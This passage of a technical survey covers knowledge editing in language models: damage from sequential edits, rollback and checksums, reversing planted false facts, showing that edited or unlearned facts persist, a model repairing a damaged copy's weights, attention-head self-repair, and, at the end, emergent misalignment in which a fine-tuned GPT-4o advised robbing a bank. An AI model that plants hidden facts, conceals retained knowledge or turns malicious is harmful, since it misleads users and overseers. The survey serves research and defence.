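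The usual scoring does detect some of the collapse after 1,000 edits. ROME's reliability was at most 11.4% and MEMIT's at most 5.8% under that scoring too. But FT-M on Llama-3-8B scored 92.5% under the usual scoring and only 22.9% on the realistic test. Better scoring of answers would fix this discrepancy, but it would not necessarily reveal a change in how the model arrives at its answers.

### Choosing between memory and a document

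Many systems will combine editing with retrieval, in which a program called a retriever finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. When a document contradicts a fact stored in the model, the output has to follow one or the other. The preprint *Sequential knowledge editing* (Anand, 2026) tests whether editing a thousand facts changes which one the output follows for unedited facts.

The main experiments use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1,000 edits from CounterFact. The test questions, or probes, share no subject with the edits. Anand started with 500 probes and kept the 174 that the unedited model answered correctly and confidently under three different prompt templates. Each probe has two candidate answers: y_mem, which the unedited model gives from memory, and a rival, y_alt. The experiment puts a passage c in front of the question q and compares their probabilities:

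M(q, c) = log P(y_alt | q, c) − log P(y_mem | q, c)

M is the log odds of the rival answer against the remembered one. It is zero when the model assigns them equal probability. With natural logarithms, an M of 2.3 means the rival is ten times as probable as the remembered answer, and −2.3 means the reverse.

Every probe comes with four passages. One agrees with the model's memory. The other three assert the same conflicting answer, one as a genuine update, one as a plain false claim, and one with an unsupported appeal to authority. Ideally the model follows the update and rejects the other two. Because the three conflicting passages differ only in framing, the experiment measures how well a model responds to framing. Judging evidence in real documents also involves dates, sources and plausibility.

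In Anand's analysis, a positive margin means the model favours the answer in the passage. In a pilot with 1,000 LoRA edits, the standard deviation of the margins for false claims fell from 12.08 to 5.56. The average margin fell by only 2.70 because some margins rose while others fell, so it reflects little of this change. The median change was −6.06.

A smaller spread can be harmless. If every margin shrank by half, the model would still make the same choices and rank them in the same order of confidence. To measure harm, Anand imagines a system that answers only when the margin is large. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots risk at every level of coverage, and the area under it is roughly the average risk across all levels.

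Suppose a model makes four decisions, one of them wrong, and we track its error rate as we count its answers from the largest margin to the smallest. If the wrong answer has the smallest margin, the error rate is 0 after one, two and three answers and 1/4 after all four, which averages 0.06. If the wrong answer has the largest margin, the error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.52. Accuracy is 75% in both cases, but the margin helps decide when to abstain only in the first. This average, the area under the risk-coverage curve, also rises when a model makes more mistakes, so it reflects accuracy as well as ranking.

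### The same exam score, worse decisions

Anand measures general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 0.25. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Qwen2.5-7B after 1,000 edits | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread of margins, relative to unedited | Rise in area |
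|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |

The gentle LoRA uses cautious settings that Anand chose using only edit success and locality. It left the MMLU score unchanged but raised the area twenty times as much as noise did. Editing also raised the error rate from 21.7% to 34.2% among the most confident quarter of decisions, which are the ones a system that can abstain would act on.

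An identical exam score doesn't prove that a model has lost nothing. Every MMLU score in the preprint is a multiple of 0.0025, which suggests an exam of about 400 questions. Both models would then have got 251 right, but not necessarily the same 251, because a negative flip on one question and a gain on another cancel out. One of the noise runs raised the score to 0.6450.

The two editing methods had opposite effects on whether the model relied on its memory or the passage. The median margin moved by −8.47 with the gentle LoRA, toward memory, and by +1.69 with MEMIT, toward the passage. A tester who only counted how often the model followed documents might have taken either change for an improvement. The area rose by about 0.10 in both cases.

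Anand built a small document collection to test whether this matters outside a choice between two fixed answers. It holds a correct, an outdated and an adversarial document for each probe, plus 600 irrelevant documents. A retriever picked three documents per question once, and every version of the model received the same three. The unedited model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly. After 1,000 edits, accuracy was 47.1% with the gentle LoRA and 45.4% with MEMIT. This was a stress test, because the retriever found all three competing documents for every question, and ordinary use would contain fewer conflicts.

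Across five checkpoints, the area correctly predicted which versions of the model would do worse in this test. It is less useful for single answers. Given one fact that failed after the LoRA edits and one that did not, the edited model's margin identified the failure 70.1% of the time. For MEMIT edits, the figure was 51.3%, barely better than chance and lower than the 60.3% achieved using the unedited model's confidence.

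A tester also could not have found the cause by checking layers separately. MEMIT changes five matrices in different layers. When Anand applied each change on its own to the original model, the spread stayed within 3% of its old value, but all five together reduced it by 38%. Removing any one change from the edited model undid only about half of the effect.

### What the noise controls rule out

Any change to the weights might disturb the margins a little, so the edits need a control. The simplest one adds random noise to the same layers, with the same norm in each layer as the edits. The noise raised the area by only 0.005, so the size of the update alone can't explain the harm, which is what the algebra of ROME would suggest.

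But noise of that size leaves the model almost intact, so editing might still make the model worse at everything, including this. To test that, Anand increased the noise in five steps until it did serious damage. The strongest noise cut MMLU to 0.3725 but raised the area by 0.088, less than MEMIT raised it with MMLU at 0.6050. In another comparison, noise that lowered MMLU to 0.5650 left the spread much wider than MEMIT did. The difference between the two spread ratios for false claims was 0.366, with a 95% interval from 0.276 to 0.452.

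The argument depends on which measure of damage is used for matching. The gentle LoRA tripled perplexity to 28.96, so it did considerable general damage regardless of its MMLU score. The strongest noise raised perplexity to 25.97 and increased the area by 0.088, compared with 0.107 for the LoRA, so matching on perplexity reduces the gap from 0.10 to about 0.02. Anand reports the rise in perplexity but found no measure of damage that accounts for the whole gap. MEMIT is the more convincing case because it barely raised perplexity. The noise that lowered MMLU to 0.5650 had a slightly higher perplexity than MEMIT and still narrowed the spread much less.

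To test whether the inserted facts matter at all, Anand also repeated the training with each edit given another fact's answer. With a more aggressive LoRA, 100 of these shuffled edits narrowed the spread about as much as 100 real ones, with ratios of 0.45 and 0.49. Anand concluded that this narrowing was an artefact of fine-tuning and removed the aggressive LoRA from the main results. The same explanation may apply to the narrowing under the gentle settings, because none of the 57 Qwen checkpoints listed in the preprint is a shuffled run with those settings. The loss would be just as real for a developer, but fixing it would require changing the training procedure rather than the choice of facts to edit.

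The size of the effect is also uncertain. On Qwen, Anand ran the gentle LoRA with the edits in only one order. On Mistral-7B, he tried three orders of the same 1,000 edits, and the area rose by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149. All three increases are far above the noise control, so the direction of the effect is the same on a second model, but its size varies threefold with the order alone. The work also has a single author and used 174 probes in the main experiment, so somebody else needs to replicate it.

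### Perfect edit scores from broken models

Anand tested five pairings of a model with an editing method (MEMIT, AlphaEdit or the aggressive LoRA). After 1,000 edits, three of the pairings had fallen to the level of guessing on MMLU. AlphaEdit on Qwen scored 0.2750, MEMIT on Mistral 0.2425 and the aggressive LoRA on Mistral 0.2125. Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and locality looked normal.

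A model that produces nonsense can still pass an edit success test, because the test often compares only two answers and the model can still rank those two correctly. Locality on CounterFact has the same weakness, since a model that ranked the two answers at random would pass about half of the checks. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, ROME and MEMIT scored about 50%, which is close to what a completely broken model would get.

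The severity of AlphaEdit's collapse varied with the order and batch size of the edits. With the edits in two other orders, MMLU ended at 0.2450 and 0.5175. Batches of 200 edits left it at 0.5750, and batches of 50 at 0.2275. Anand used the published settings except for estimating the layer statistics from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000. AlphaEdit uses those statistics to find the directions it should protect, so the smaller sample may have weakened the method. In tests by Suresh and Hariharan, which used the original code, AlphaEdit stayed stable well past 1,000 edits. Anand's result does show that a model can fail completely without any sign of it in the scores that editing papers usually report.

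### Why other studies find little harm

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, made 100 medical edits in sequence with AlphaEdit and found general abilities nearly unchanged. For an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 79.2% to 78.5%, and the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 77.9% to 76.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score rose from 81.9% to 83.6%.

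The number of edits explains much of the apparent conflict with Anand. After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, Anand's Qwen model also had a normal MMLU score, between 0.6250 and 0.6325 depending on the order. The collapse came between 100 and 1,000 edits.

The choice of test also matters. Chen, Luo and colleagues also ran MMLU and found that the same kind of editing lowered accuracy on its medical subjects by 28.3% for Qwen and 9.5% for the larger LLaMA. Accuracy on non-medical subjects fell by 3.3% for that LLaMA. The harm was greatest in areas close to the subject of the edits, and tests such as HellaSwag and school mathematics would not reveal it.

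After 100 edits with MEMIT, Qwen's HellaSwag score fell only from 80.4% to 77.6%, while its mathematics score fell from 81.9% to 1.1%. HellaSwag only requires the model to choose between given endings, but a mathematics problem requires it to write out a solution, which one bad step can ruin. These results are hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, which concluded from experiments on Llama2-7B that editing affects a model's different abilities roughly equally.

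It is also surprising given Anand's finding that Qwen scored 0.6050 on MMLU after ten times as many MEMIT edits. The most likely reason is that Anand applied the edits in batches of 100, whereas Chen, Luo and colleagues made them one at a time. Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT performs much worse with smaller batches. Anand also used different tests, which did not include written mathematics, so MMLU may have missed a loss of that kind.

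Gao and colleagues use a different method and models of a different size. They present each new fact in a background story and have the model answer questions that use the fact as one step in a longer chain of reasoning. A copy of the model that can see the story serves as the teacher. The student, which usually can't see the story, learns to produce the same answers through a LoRA adapter. MMLU scores hardly changed. Qwen3-32B went from 86.8% to between 86.1% and 86.8%, and Llama 3.1-70B went from 85.1% to between 85.0% and 85.2%.

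Even so, answers about neighbouring facts got worse. On one set of counterfactual edits, Qwen3's accuracy on these facts fell from 96.5% before training to 83.3% afterwards when it answered without reasoning first. Two other editing baselines, ROME and AlphaEdit, scored lower, at 69.9% and 76.1%, so the stories seem to help. But a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the drop in accuracy.

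Most other reports of little harm come from papers that propose the method being tested. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) finds general scores comparable to the original model's after 3,000 edits, and *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) reports almost no loss after 10,000. In *ManiEdit* (2026), scores stay close to the original after 500 edits to Qwen2.5-7B with the new method, but fall to nearly zero after 100 edits with two rival methods. Researchers usually know how to tune their own method better than its rivals, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. After edits with a version of MEMIT, the average score over six tasks stayed within 0.5 points of the original for one model and 1.8 for the other, though a gain on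 one task can offset a drop on another.

The general tests in these four papers are exams, mathematics problems and classification tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive. None of them requires a model to choose between its memory and a document. Story-based training, or any of these newer methods, may also preserve that judgement, but a steady MMLU score can't show that it does, because Anand's gentle LoRA kept a steady score without preserving the judgement.

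## Can a change be undone, and does undoing it bring the original back?

If someone saved a model's old weights, a developer can undo a bad edit exactly by copying them back. Without a saved copy, the developer has to recover the old weights, or at least the old answers, from the edited model. Several recent methods attempt this. The best recover most of the old answers, but none recovers the old weights.

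### With a saved copy

A developer can use a checksum to confirm that a rollback worked. A checksum program reads a file and computes a short string from every bit in it. The same file always produces the same string, and changing one digit of one weight produces a completely different one. For a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody has found two different files with the same string. So if a developer records the string when saving the copy and later gets the same string from the restored files, every weight is as it was. The developer doesn't have to run the model to check this. The string has to be recorded while the model is sound, and it should be stored where a person tampering with the weights can't reach it.

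But the answers users see depend on more than the weights. The operator of a chatbot usually puts a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, in front of every conversation. If somebody has rewritten it since the copy was saved, the restored model will run with the new instructions. The documents a retriever supplies and the settings that control how randomly the model picks its next token may also have changed. When OpenAI went back to an earlier GPT-4o in 2025, for example, restoring the old weights would not by itself have guaranteed the same answers as before.

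The number format can also differ. Many developers store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. To save memory, an operator may convert them to an even smaller format when loading the model. The file's checksum still matches, but the model computes with different numbers. Conversely, saving the same weights in another file layout changes the checksum.

A single changed answer after a rollback doesn't show that the rollback failed, because the same weights, format and prompt can produce different answers. A computer rounds after each addition, so the sum of a long list depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can vary with the serving software, the hardware, and how many other requests the machine is processing. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in rounding can decide which one comes next, and the rest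 of the answer depends on that token. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, ran the same weights twice with the same random seeds, which fix the random choices, and found answers that began alike and then diverged.

### With a record of the change

Suppose the developer has no copy of the old matrix W but did keep the update U that the editing method added to it. Subtracting U from the edited matrix gives W back in exact arithmetic, but may not when values are rounded. If a bf16 weight of 0.0111 receives an update of 1, the sum is 1.0111, which bf16 rounds to 1.0078. Subtracting 1 then leaves 0.0078. Most updates to a single weight are far smaller, and so are the errors, but the restored matrix's checksum would probably still not match the original's.

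Later edits cause a bigger problem. Suppose the developer made two edits, U₁ and then U₂, and wants to withdraw only the first. The editing method chose U₂ so that W + U₁ + U₂ returns the value v₂ for the key k₂. Without U₁, the layer returns v₂ − U₁k₂ instead. By the ROME formula, U₁k₂ is zero only if the second key has no overlap with the first edit, so withdrawing one correction usually changes the results of later ones. The clean solution is to restore the weights from before the first edit and redo the later edits, though keeping edits in an unmerged adapter avoids these problems.

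### From the edited weights alone

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses a harder case, in which someone has planted a false fact in a model and passed the model on. The recipient has neither the original weights nor any information about the content of the edit.

Their method uses the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces:

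M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction v in the input and produces an output along one direction u. Its strength is the singular value σ, and the strongest piece comes first. A ROME update is also a rank-one matrix, and often a strong one, because it has to override what the layer used to return for that subject. If the update is stronger than anything else in the matrix, it should appear almost unchanged as the first piece. The recipient can then delete that piece without knowing which fact it held.

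A little algebra shows what else this deletes. Write the update as s·uvᵀ, where u and v have length one and s is its strength. If s is much larger than every singular value of the old matrix W, deleting the first piece leaves approximately

(I − uuᵀ) W (I − vvᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. This is the old matrix, except that it no longer responds to v or produces any output along u. If W were the identity in 1,000 dimensions, and u and v were two of its axes, the method would restore the other 998 and lose those two. The edit would be gone, but the original would not quite be back.

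The old answer can still return. In a ROME update, v points along C⁻¹k*, which usually differs from the direction of the key k*. The part of k* perpendicular to v still passes through the old weights and may be large enough for the model to answer as before.

Youssef and colleagues tested this on 310 single ROME edits in each of four models. They counted an edit as reversed if the model's most probable next token again matched the original model's.

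| Model | Reversed after deleting one piece | Best rate (pieces deleted) | Edited answer still there at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 94.5% (11) | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% (14) | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% (15) | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 62.9% (13) | 26.1% |

In GPT2-XL, the first piece nearly matches the update, with a maximum cosine similarity of 0.98 between their rows, where 1 means the same direction. In Llama 3, the maximum is only 0.20, and the next three pieces resemble the update at least as much as the first does. The edit in Llama 3 is spread over several pieces, so deleting one of them does little to undo it.

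The edited answer almost disappears except with Qwen, but the old one does not always replace it. On GPT-J, about 18% of the edits ended with neither answer. This is roughly what we would expect from the algebra, since deleting a piece of the edited matrix removes some of the old matrix along with the edit.

Reversing an edit also brings the model's wider behaviour closer to the original. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another, and is zero if they are identical. On the edited prompts, the divergence between the original and edited GPT-J averaged 11.57, and reversal reduced it to 0.22. For Qwen2.5, it fell only from 8.99 to 1.53. Reversed copies of Llama 3 did about as well as the edited copies on six general language tasks, but this comparison did not include the original model.

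The success rates include reversals that restored no fact. The original Llama 3 continued "Core 2 was created by" with "the same team that brought". An edit changed the answer to "Apple", and reversing the edit brought back the original continuation. This fully restored the output, but it restored no fact about who made the processor because the original continuation did not state one. GPT-J originally continued "Malha, in" with "the state of São", and after reversal it gave "the north of the country". This also counts as a success because the first token matches.

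### Edits that are harder to find

The method works less well when an edit is spread over several matrices, as with MEMIT. The best rates for single MEMIT edits were 54.9% on Qwen2.5 and 74.8% on Mistral 7B. After a batch of 1,000 edits they fell to 47% and 67%.

Youssef and colleagues reversed 81% of single AlphaEdit edits on GPT2-XL and 64% on Llama 3, but they had to delete 475 and 2,162 pieces, respectively, from every edited matrix. Such a matrix in Llama 3 has at most 4,096 pieces, so they deleted more than half of them. They think AlphaEdit's projection away from the protected keys makes an edit less pronounced. If so, the step that protects neighbouring facts also makes the edit harder to find and remove.

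A recipient in that situation would also have to guess how many pieces to delete, since finding the best number requires the original model's answers. The guess hardly matters for ROME, because deleting any number from 10 to 15 gives similar results. It matters a lot for MEND, a method that trains a second network to produce the edits. On GPT-J, deleting one piece reversed 71.0% of MEND edits, while deleting two reversed 11.0%.

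The recipient also has to find the edited matrix. In one test proposed by Youssef and colleagues, the recipient deletes between 0 and 15 pieces from a matrix and counts how many different continuations the model produces for the same ordinary text. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 with an edited matrix and 1.37 with an unedited one. The gap was smaller on Llama 3, which averaged 1.84 and 1.36.

### Undoing some edits and keeping others

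Deleting whole pieces undoes every edit in a matrix, including the useful ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to remove only chosen edits. They hypothesize that any one edit depends on only a few of the thousands of entries in the vectors u and v of each piece. They therefore multiply each entry in the strongest pieces by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and train the gates until the chosen facts change back.

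The original model is not available as a training target in this setting, so Jiang and colleagues use the model that remains after deleting the strongest pieces. They train the gates to reproduce that model's output on the chosen facts. A penalty discourages changes at any token except the last one of the subject's name, where these editing methods write their facts. The user has to supply a list of the edits to reverse, but doesn't need the old answers or a list of the edits to keep.

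In one experiment, researchers made 100 edits to a model and then reversed 50 of them. For comparison, they also used AlphaEdit to edit the 50 facts back, with the same stand-in as the target.

| 100 CounterFact edits, 50 to reverse | Deleting whole pieces | Gates | Editing back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL after ROME: facts that match the original again | 95% | 96% | 85% |
| GPT2-XL after ROME: other edits that survive | 21% | 74% | 85% |
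| Llama 3 8B after AlphaEdit: facts that match the original again | 51% | 50% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B after AlphaEdit: other edits that survive | 35% | 57% | 79% |

On GPT2-XL, the gates kept most of the other edits without weakening the reversal. On Llama 3, the 50% result is much weaker than it looks, because 26% of the facts already matched the original model's next token before the reversal. The gates are trained to imitate the stand-in, the model with pieces deleted, so if deletion recovers only half of the old answers, the gates can hardly recover more.

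Editing the facts back kept more of the other edits in both cases, so there is a good case for using this simpler method on this test set. The gates did better on ZsRE, where they kept 77% of the other edits with ROME on GPT2-XL, compared with 47% for editing the facts back.

### Was the old fact ever erased?

In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) recover old answers without changing the edited weights. Their method, MEMENTO, puts 16 trained vectors in front of the question, as if they were extra tokens. Training adjusts these vectors to make the old answer probable, and more probable than the new one. It also rewards agreement with the original model's next-token probabilities and penalises any effect on unrelated text.

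The same 16 vectors have to work for every fact. Baser and colleagues trained them on 1,000 edited facts and tested them on 1,000 others, across three models and five editing methods. With these vectors, the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's for an average of 80.07% of the test facts. They also searched for a prefix of ordinary tokens, which anyone could type into a chat window, and it recovered the original prediction for 49.0%.

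Baser and colleagues compare MEMENTO with One Mask, a method Holmov and colleagues published in 2026. One Mask learns a single pattern of weights to switch off in the edited layers, and that pattern has to reverse many edits. They report a relative improvement of 9.58% over One Mask, which puts One Mask at about 73%. On GPT2-XL, the mask was as good as the prefix for one editing method and better for two.

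The methods ask for quite different things.

| Method | What it needs from the original model | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Saved copy | All the weights | – |
| Recorded update | Nothing | The update, and a record of later edits |
| Deleting the strongest pieces | Nothing | The location of the edited matrices |
| Gates | Nothing | The location, and a list of edits to reverse |
| Shared mask | Presumably the old answers to the training facts | The location, and examples of edited facts |
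| Trained prefix | The old answers and output probabilities for the training facts | Examples of edited facts, but nothing from the original once training is over |

The prefix gives the most direct evidence that editing leaves the old facts in place. The prefix's sixteen vectors were trained on one set of facts and cannot contain the answers to another set, so those answers must come from the edited weights. This fits the algebra of ROME, which adds an update to one matrix and leaves the other layers that help recall the fact unchanged. Baser and colleagues cautiously conclude that editing may suppress a fact without eliminating it.

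Another possible explanation is that the model guesses. One CounterFact edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, and another moves the Autonomous University of Madrid to Sweden. A model that had lost both original facts could still infer them from the names, so a prefix that pushed it to rely on the names would seem to recover the lost knowledge. When trained on unedited models, the prefix also raised their recall of facts by 53.9% relative to ordinary questioning. A better test would use invented subjects whose facts the model learned in training but could not have inferred from their names.

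A failure to recover a fact is even harder to interpret. If Baser and colleagues had only tried prefixes made of ordinary tokens, half of the facts would have looked erased, but trained vectors recovered many of those. The remaining fifth may be gone, or a better method might recover them. This matters little to a developer correcting an outdated fact, because the edited model gives the new answer in normal use. But such an edit is not a reliable way to remove private data.

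### Repairing a copy with overwritten weights

An edit adds to the old weights, so in a sense they are still there. Fan and colleagues studied damage that completely erases the old values. In Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 64 layers, they replaced eight rows of the MLP's W matrix in layer 30 with random noise 200 times as strong as the normal spread of the weights in that matrix. Each row computes one entry of the layer's output.

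On 200 held-out mathematics problems, the original model scored 58.5% and the damaged copy scored 0.0%. The copy lost track of the numbers in a problem, and either stopped without giving an answer or repeated itself until it reached the token limit.

The undamaged model then had to repair the copy. It could run Python code to read and change the copy's weights and could test the copy up to 20 times, but the software blocked any kind of training. The instructions stated that some values were corrupt, but not which ones or how they had been corrupted.

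The model first examined the copy's activations, which grew enormously from layer to layer, and guessed wrongly that the fault lay in the earliest layers. After several failed edits, it compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median weight. The largest was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 times the median in the others. The model then wrote a rule that capped weights at 15 times the median, and applied it to the damaged matrix and 19 others in layers 0 to 10.

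| Version of the model | Held-out mathematics |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% |
| Damaged copy | 0.0% |
| After the whole repair | 33.0% |
| After only the change to the damaged matrix | 55.0% |

The change to the damaged matrix was almost enough by itself. Capping the largest weights in the 19 undamaged matrices caused a loss of 22 points, about six times the loss that would have remained without that step. The repair, rather than the noise, therefore caused most of the final shortfall.

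The editing model had no good way to detect this. In its last test, the repaired copy solved 26.7% of the problems, up from none for the damaged copy, and the editing model judged that the edits worked well. But it had no score for the original on the same problems, and 26.7% may be half of what the original achieved. It also submitted the 20 changes together. Testing the change to the damaged matrix alone would have shown that the other 19 did harm.

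The repair carried over to tasks not used in it. On six sets of questions about images, the damaged copy scored 7.3% and the repaired copy 70.2%, which is 83% of the original's score. In mathematics, the repaired copy reached only 56% of the original's score, probably because a mathematics problem requires a long chain of steps, any of which can go wrong. Many of the image questions have short answers, and some are yes-or-no questions that a guess gets right half of the time.

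### What came back, and what did not

The repair restored none of the original values in the eight rows, and Fan and colleagues found no correlation between the repaired values and the originals. The largest original weight in those rows was 0.071, and the largest noise value was 10.1. The repair capped weights at 0.108 in either direction, and noise that strong exceeds the cap about 96% of the time. The repaired rows therefore consist almost entirely of 0.108 and −0.108, matching the sign of the noise.

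The model can work with eight rows of random signs because losing the original values does little harm unless the noise that replaces them is very strong. Fan and colleagues had earlier run a small test on 24 easy problems to choose the strength of the noise. The original model got 69.8% of its answers right. With the eight rows replaced by noise of 20 times the normal spread, it got 70.8%, and with noise of 60 times the spread, 66.7%. At 200 times, it got none right. The original values were equally lost in all three cases, but the strongest noise overwhelmed everything else in the model. The cap reduced that noise to about 10 times the normal spread, well within the range that did little harm.

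The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model can reconstruct lost information, because this repair did not require any reconstruction. It does show that a model can locate a fault of this kind by inspecting weights. This is difficult, as the 2B, 4B and 9B models of the same family each tried the same task on a damaged copy of themselves, and all three copies stayed at 0.0%. Each size had only one repair session, so how often the large model would succeed is unknown. A fault without such extreme values would also be much harder to spot.

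### Did the model repair itself?

Fan and colleagues say that the model "repairs a damaged copy of itself", and compare it to a broken robot that fixes itself. The first description is accurate, since "copy" makes clear that there are two sets of weights. The robot comparison is misleading because the model that did the reasoning and wrote the code was intact throughout, and was told so in its instructions. The damaged copy only supplied weights to read and answers to grade. It could not have found its own fault, because it couldn't keep track of the numbers in a mathematics problem.

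Fan and colleagues chose this arrangement so that a failure would reflect the model's skill at repair rather than the damage to its thinking. They did not block access to the clean weights on disk, but they report that no code in the session opened them. The repaired values support this, because they differ from the originals and copied weights would have matched.

The arrangement also made the repair unnecessary, because the intact model was running the whole time and its weights could have been copied. Comparing checksums for each matrix would have located the damage in layer 30, and copying that one matrix across would have restored all 58.5%. The method would be useful to somebody who has lost every clean copy, but that person would need a different model to do the editing. Fan and colleagues cite one example of a different model doing this, a blog post by Takehi and colleagues in which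 a frontier model edited the weights of a much smaller one to stop it from repeating itself.

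## Has the fault been removed, or only suppressed?

The trained prefixes of Baser and colleagues suggest that an edited model can give the new answer while its weights still hold enough to produce the old one. Similarly, when any fault stops showing, the repair may have removed its cause, or it may have left most of the cause in place and added something that outweighs it. A suppressed fault can come back when somebody trains the model further or prompts it in a way the tests did not cover.

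### When later heads make up for a missing one

A network can keep much of a behaviour after losing the part that normally produces it. Each attention layer in a transformer has several attention heads that run in parallel. If an experimenter switches off one head, later layers receive different inputs, and some later heads change their output in a way that makes up for part of the loss. This effect, called self-repair, happens within a single run, without any change to the remaining weights.

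Suppose a model should complete a sentence with "Mary" and not "John". Before computing probabilities, it gives every token a score called a logit. The margin is Mary's logit minus John's. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the margin while every other part's output stays fixed. Its total effect is how far the margin falls when the head is off and all the later parts recompute. In this invented example, head B comes after head A:

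| Contribution to the margin | A on | A off |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 |
| Head B | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Margin | 2.5 | 2.0 |

A's direct effect is 2.0, but its total effect is only 0.5 because B contributes 1.5 more when A is off. An experimenter who measured only the margin would conclude that A hardly matters.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of this kind for GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model relies mainly on three heads to produce "Mary". Switching off all three lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. If nothing else changed, the three heads' direct effect was 1.39 (the 0.28 drop in the margin plus the 1.11 rise in the backups' contribution), and the backups made up for about 80% of it.

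To check that the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues switched off the three heads again and held the eight backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57. That is about half the earlier 1.11 rise in the backups' contribution, perhaps because other parts adjusted in turn.

Researchers had known of the backups in this circuit for some years. McGrath and colleagues called the general pattern the Hydra effect in 2023, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Rushing and Nanda (2024) examined its causes in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Some causes do not involve a spare head taking over. One is LayerNorm, a step that rescales each token's vector to a standard size. If removing a head makes the vector shorter, the rescaling enlarges everything left in it, including other contributions to the right answer.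 Another is that some parts of a network normally weaken an answer, and weaken it less when the signal for that answer is already weaker.

### Finding the backups

A backup is hard to find while the part it backs up is still working. In the example, switching off B in the intact model lowers the margin by 0.5, but switching it off when A is already off lowers it by 2.0. Gong and colleagues rank heads by this growth:

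score(u) = E(u, with S off) − E(u, with S on)

S is the set of heads the experimenter has already identified, u is another head, and E is the size of the change in the model's output when u is switched off. E covers the logits of all tokens, weighted by their original probabilities, so the experimenter does not need to know which answer is right. Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can give the same results as a useless head on every measurement of a single part in the intact model.

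Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with three heads removed, where eight of the remaining 141 heads are known backups. Given one backup and one other head at random, the score ranked the backup higher 94.1% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 66.5%. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score's figure fell to about 40%, worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general. LayerNorm does not explain the result, since holding its scaling fixed raised the figure from 94.1% to 98.3%.

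The method works less well outside this well-studied circuit. Gong and colleagues applied it to twelve further cases covering four mechanisms and compared the scores with how much repair each head actually did. The two rankings agreed somewhat in eleven cases, but the average correlation was only 0.123. A developer could use the scores to decide where to look next, but not as a complete list of backups.

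Self-repair complicates any repair that deletes a component. A developer usually finds the component by switching off candidates one at a time, and a backup component can make the right candidate look unimportant. Even if the developer deletes the right one, much of the fault may remain. In GPT-2 small, 89% of the margin remained without the three main heads. Checking that the deleted heads no longer contribute would not reveal this, because their direct effect has gone to zero.

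The sensible response is to repeat the search after the deletion and test the suspected components together. In GPT-2 small, switching off the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. But each further deletion may harm useful behaviour. Gong and colleagues studied useful abilities, so it is unclear how often faults have such backups.

### Unlearned knowledge can return

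Repairs by training leave a similar doubt. After unlearning, a model may stop answering questions about the facts it was meant to forget, either because the information is gone or because the model has learned not to produce those answers. To distinguish these cases, Deeb and Roger trained unlearned models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first group (*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, 2024). The models regained most of their earlier accuracy on the facts they hadn't been retrained on.

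As with the trained prefixes, the answers can only have come from the weights. They are therefore better evidence that the information remained than relearning exactly what the model is taught again, since a model that had truly lost the information could also do that. Speed of relearning can help settle such cases. If an unlearned model recovers the facts from far fewer examples than a model that never saw them, something of the original training probably remains. A failure to recover them is again weaker evidence, because another kind of training might still bring them back.

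### A little training reverses emergent misalignment

Further training can also remove bad behaviour, sometimes with surprisingly few examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied OpenAI's model GPT-4o after fine-tuning on code with security holes. Training on such code or on bad advice can make a model behave maliciously on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A copy of GPT-4o trained to give wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly.

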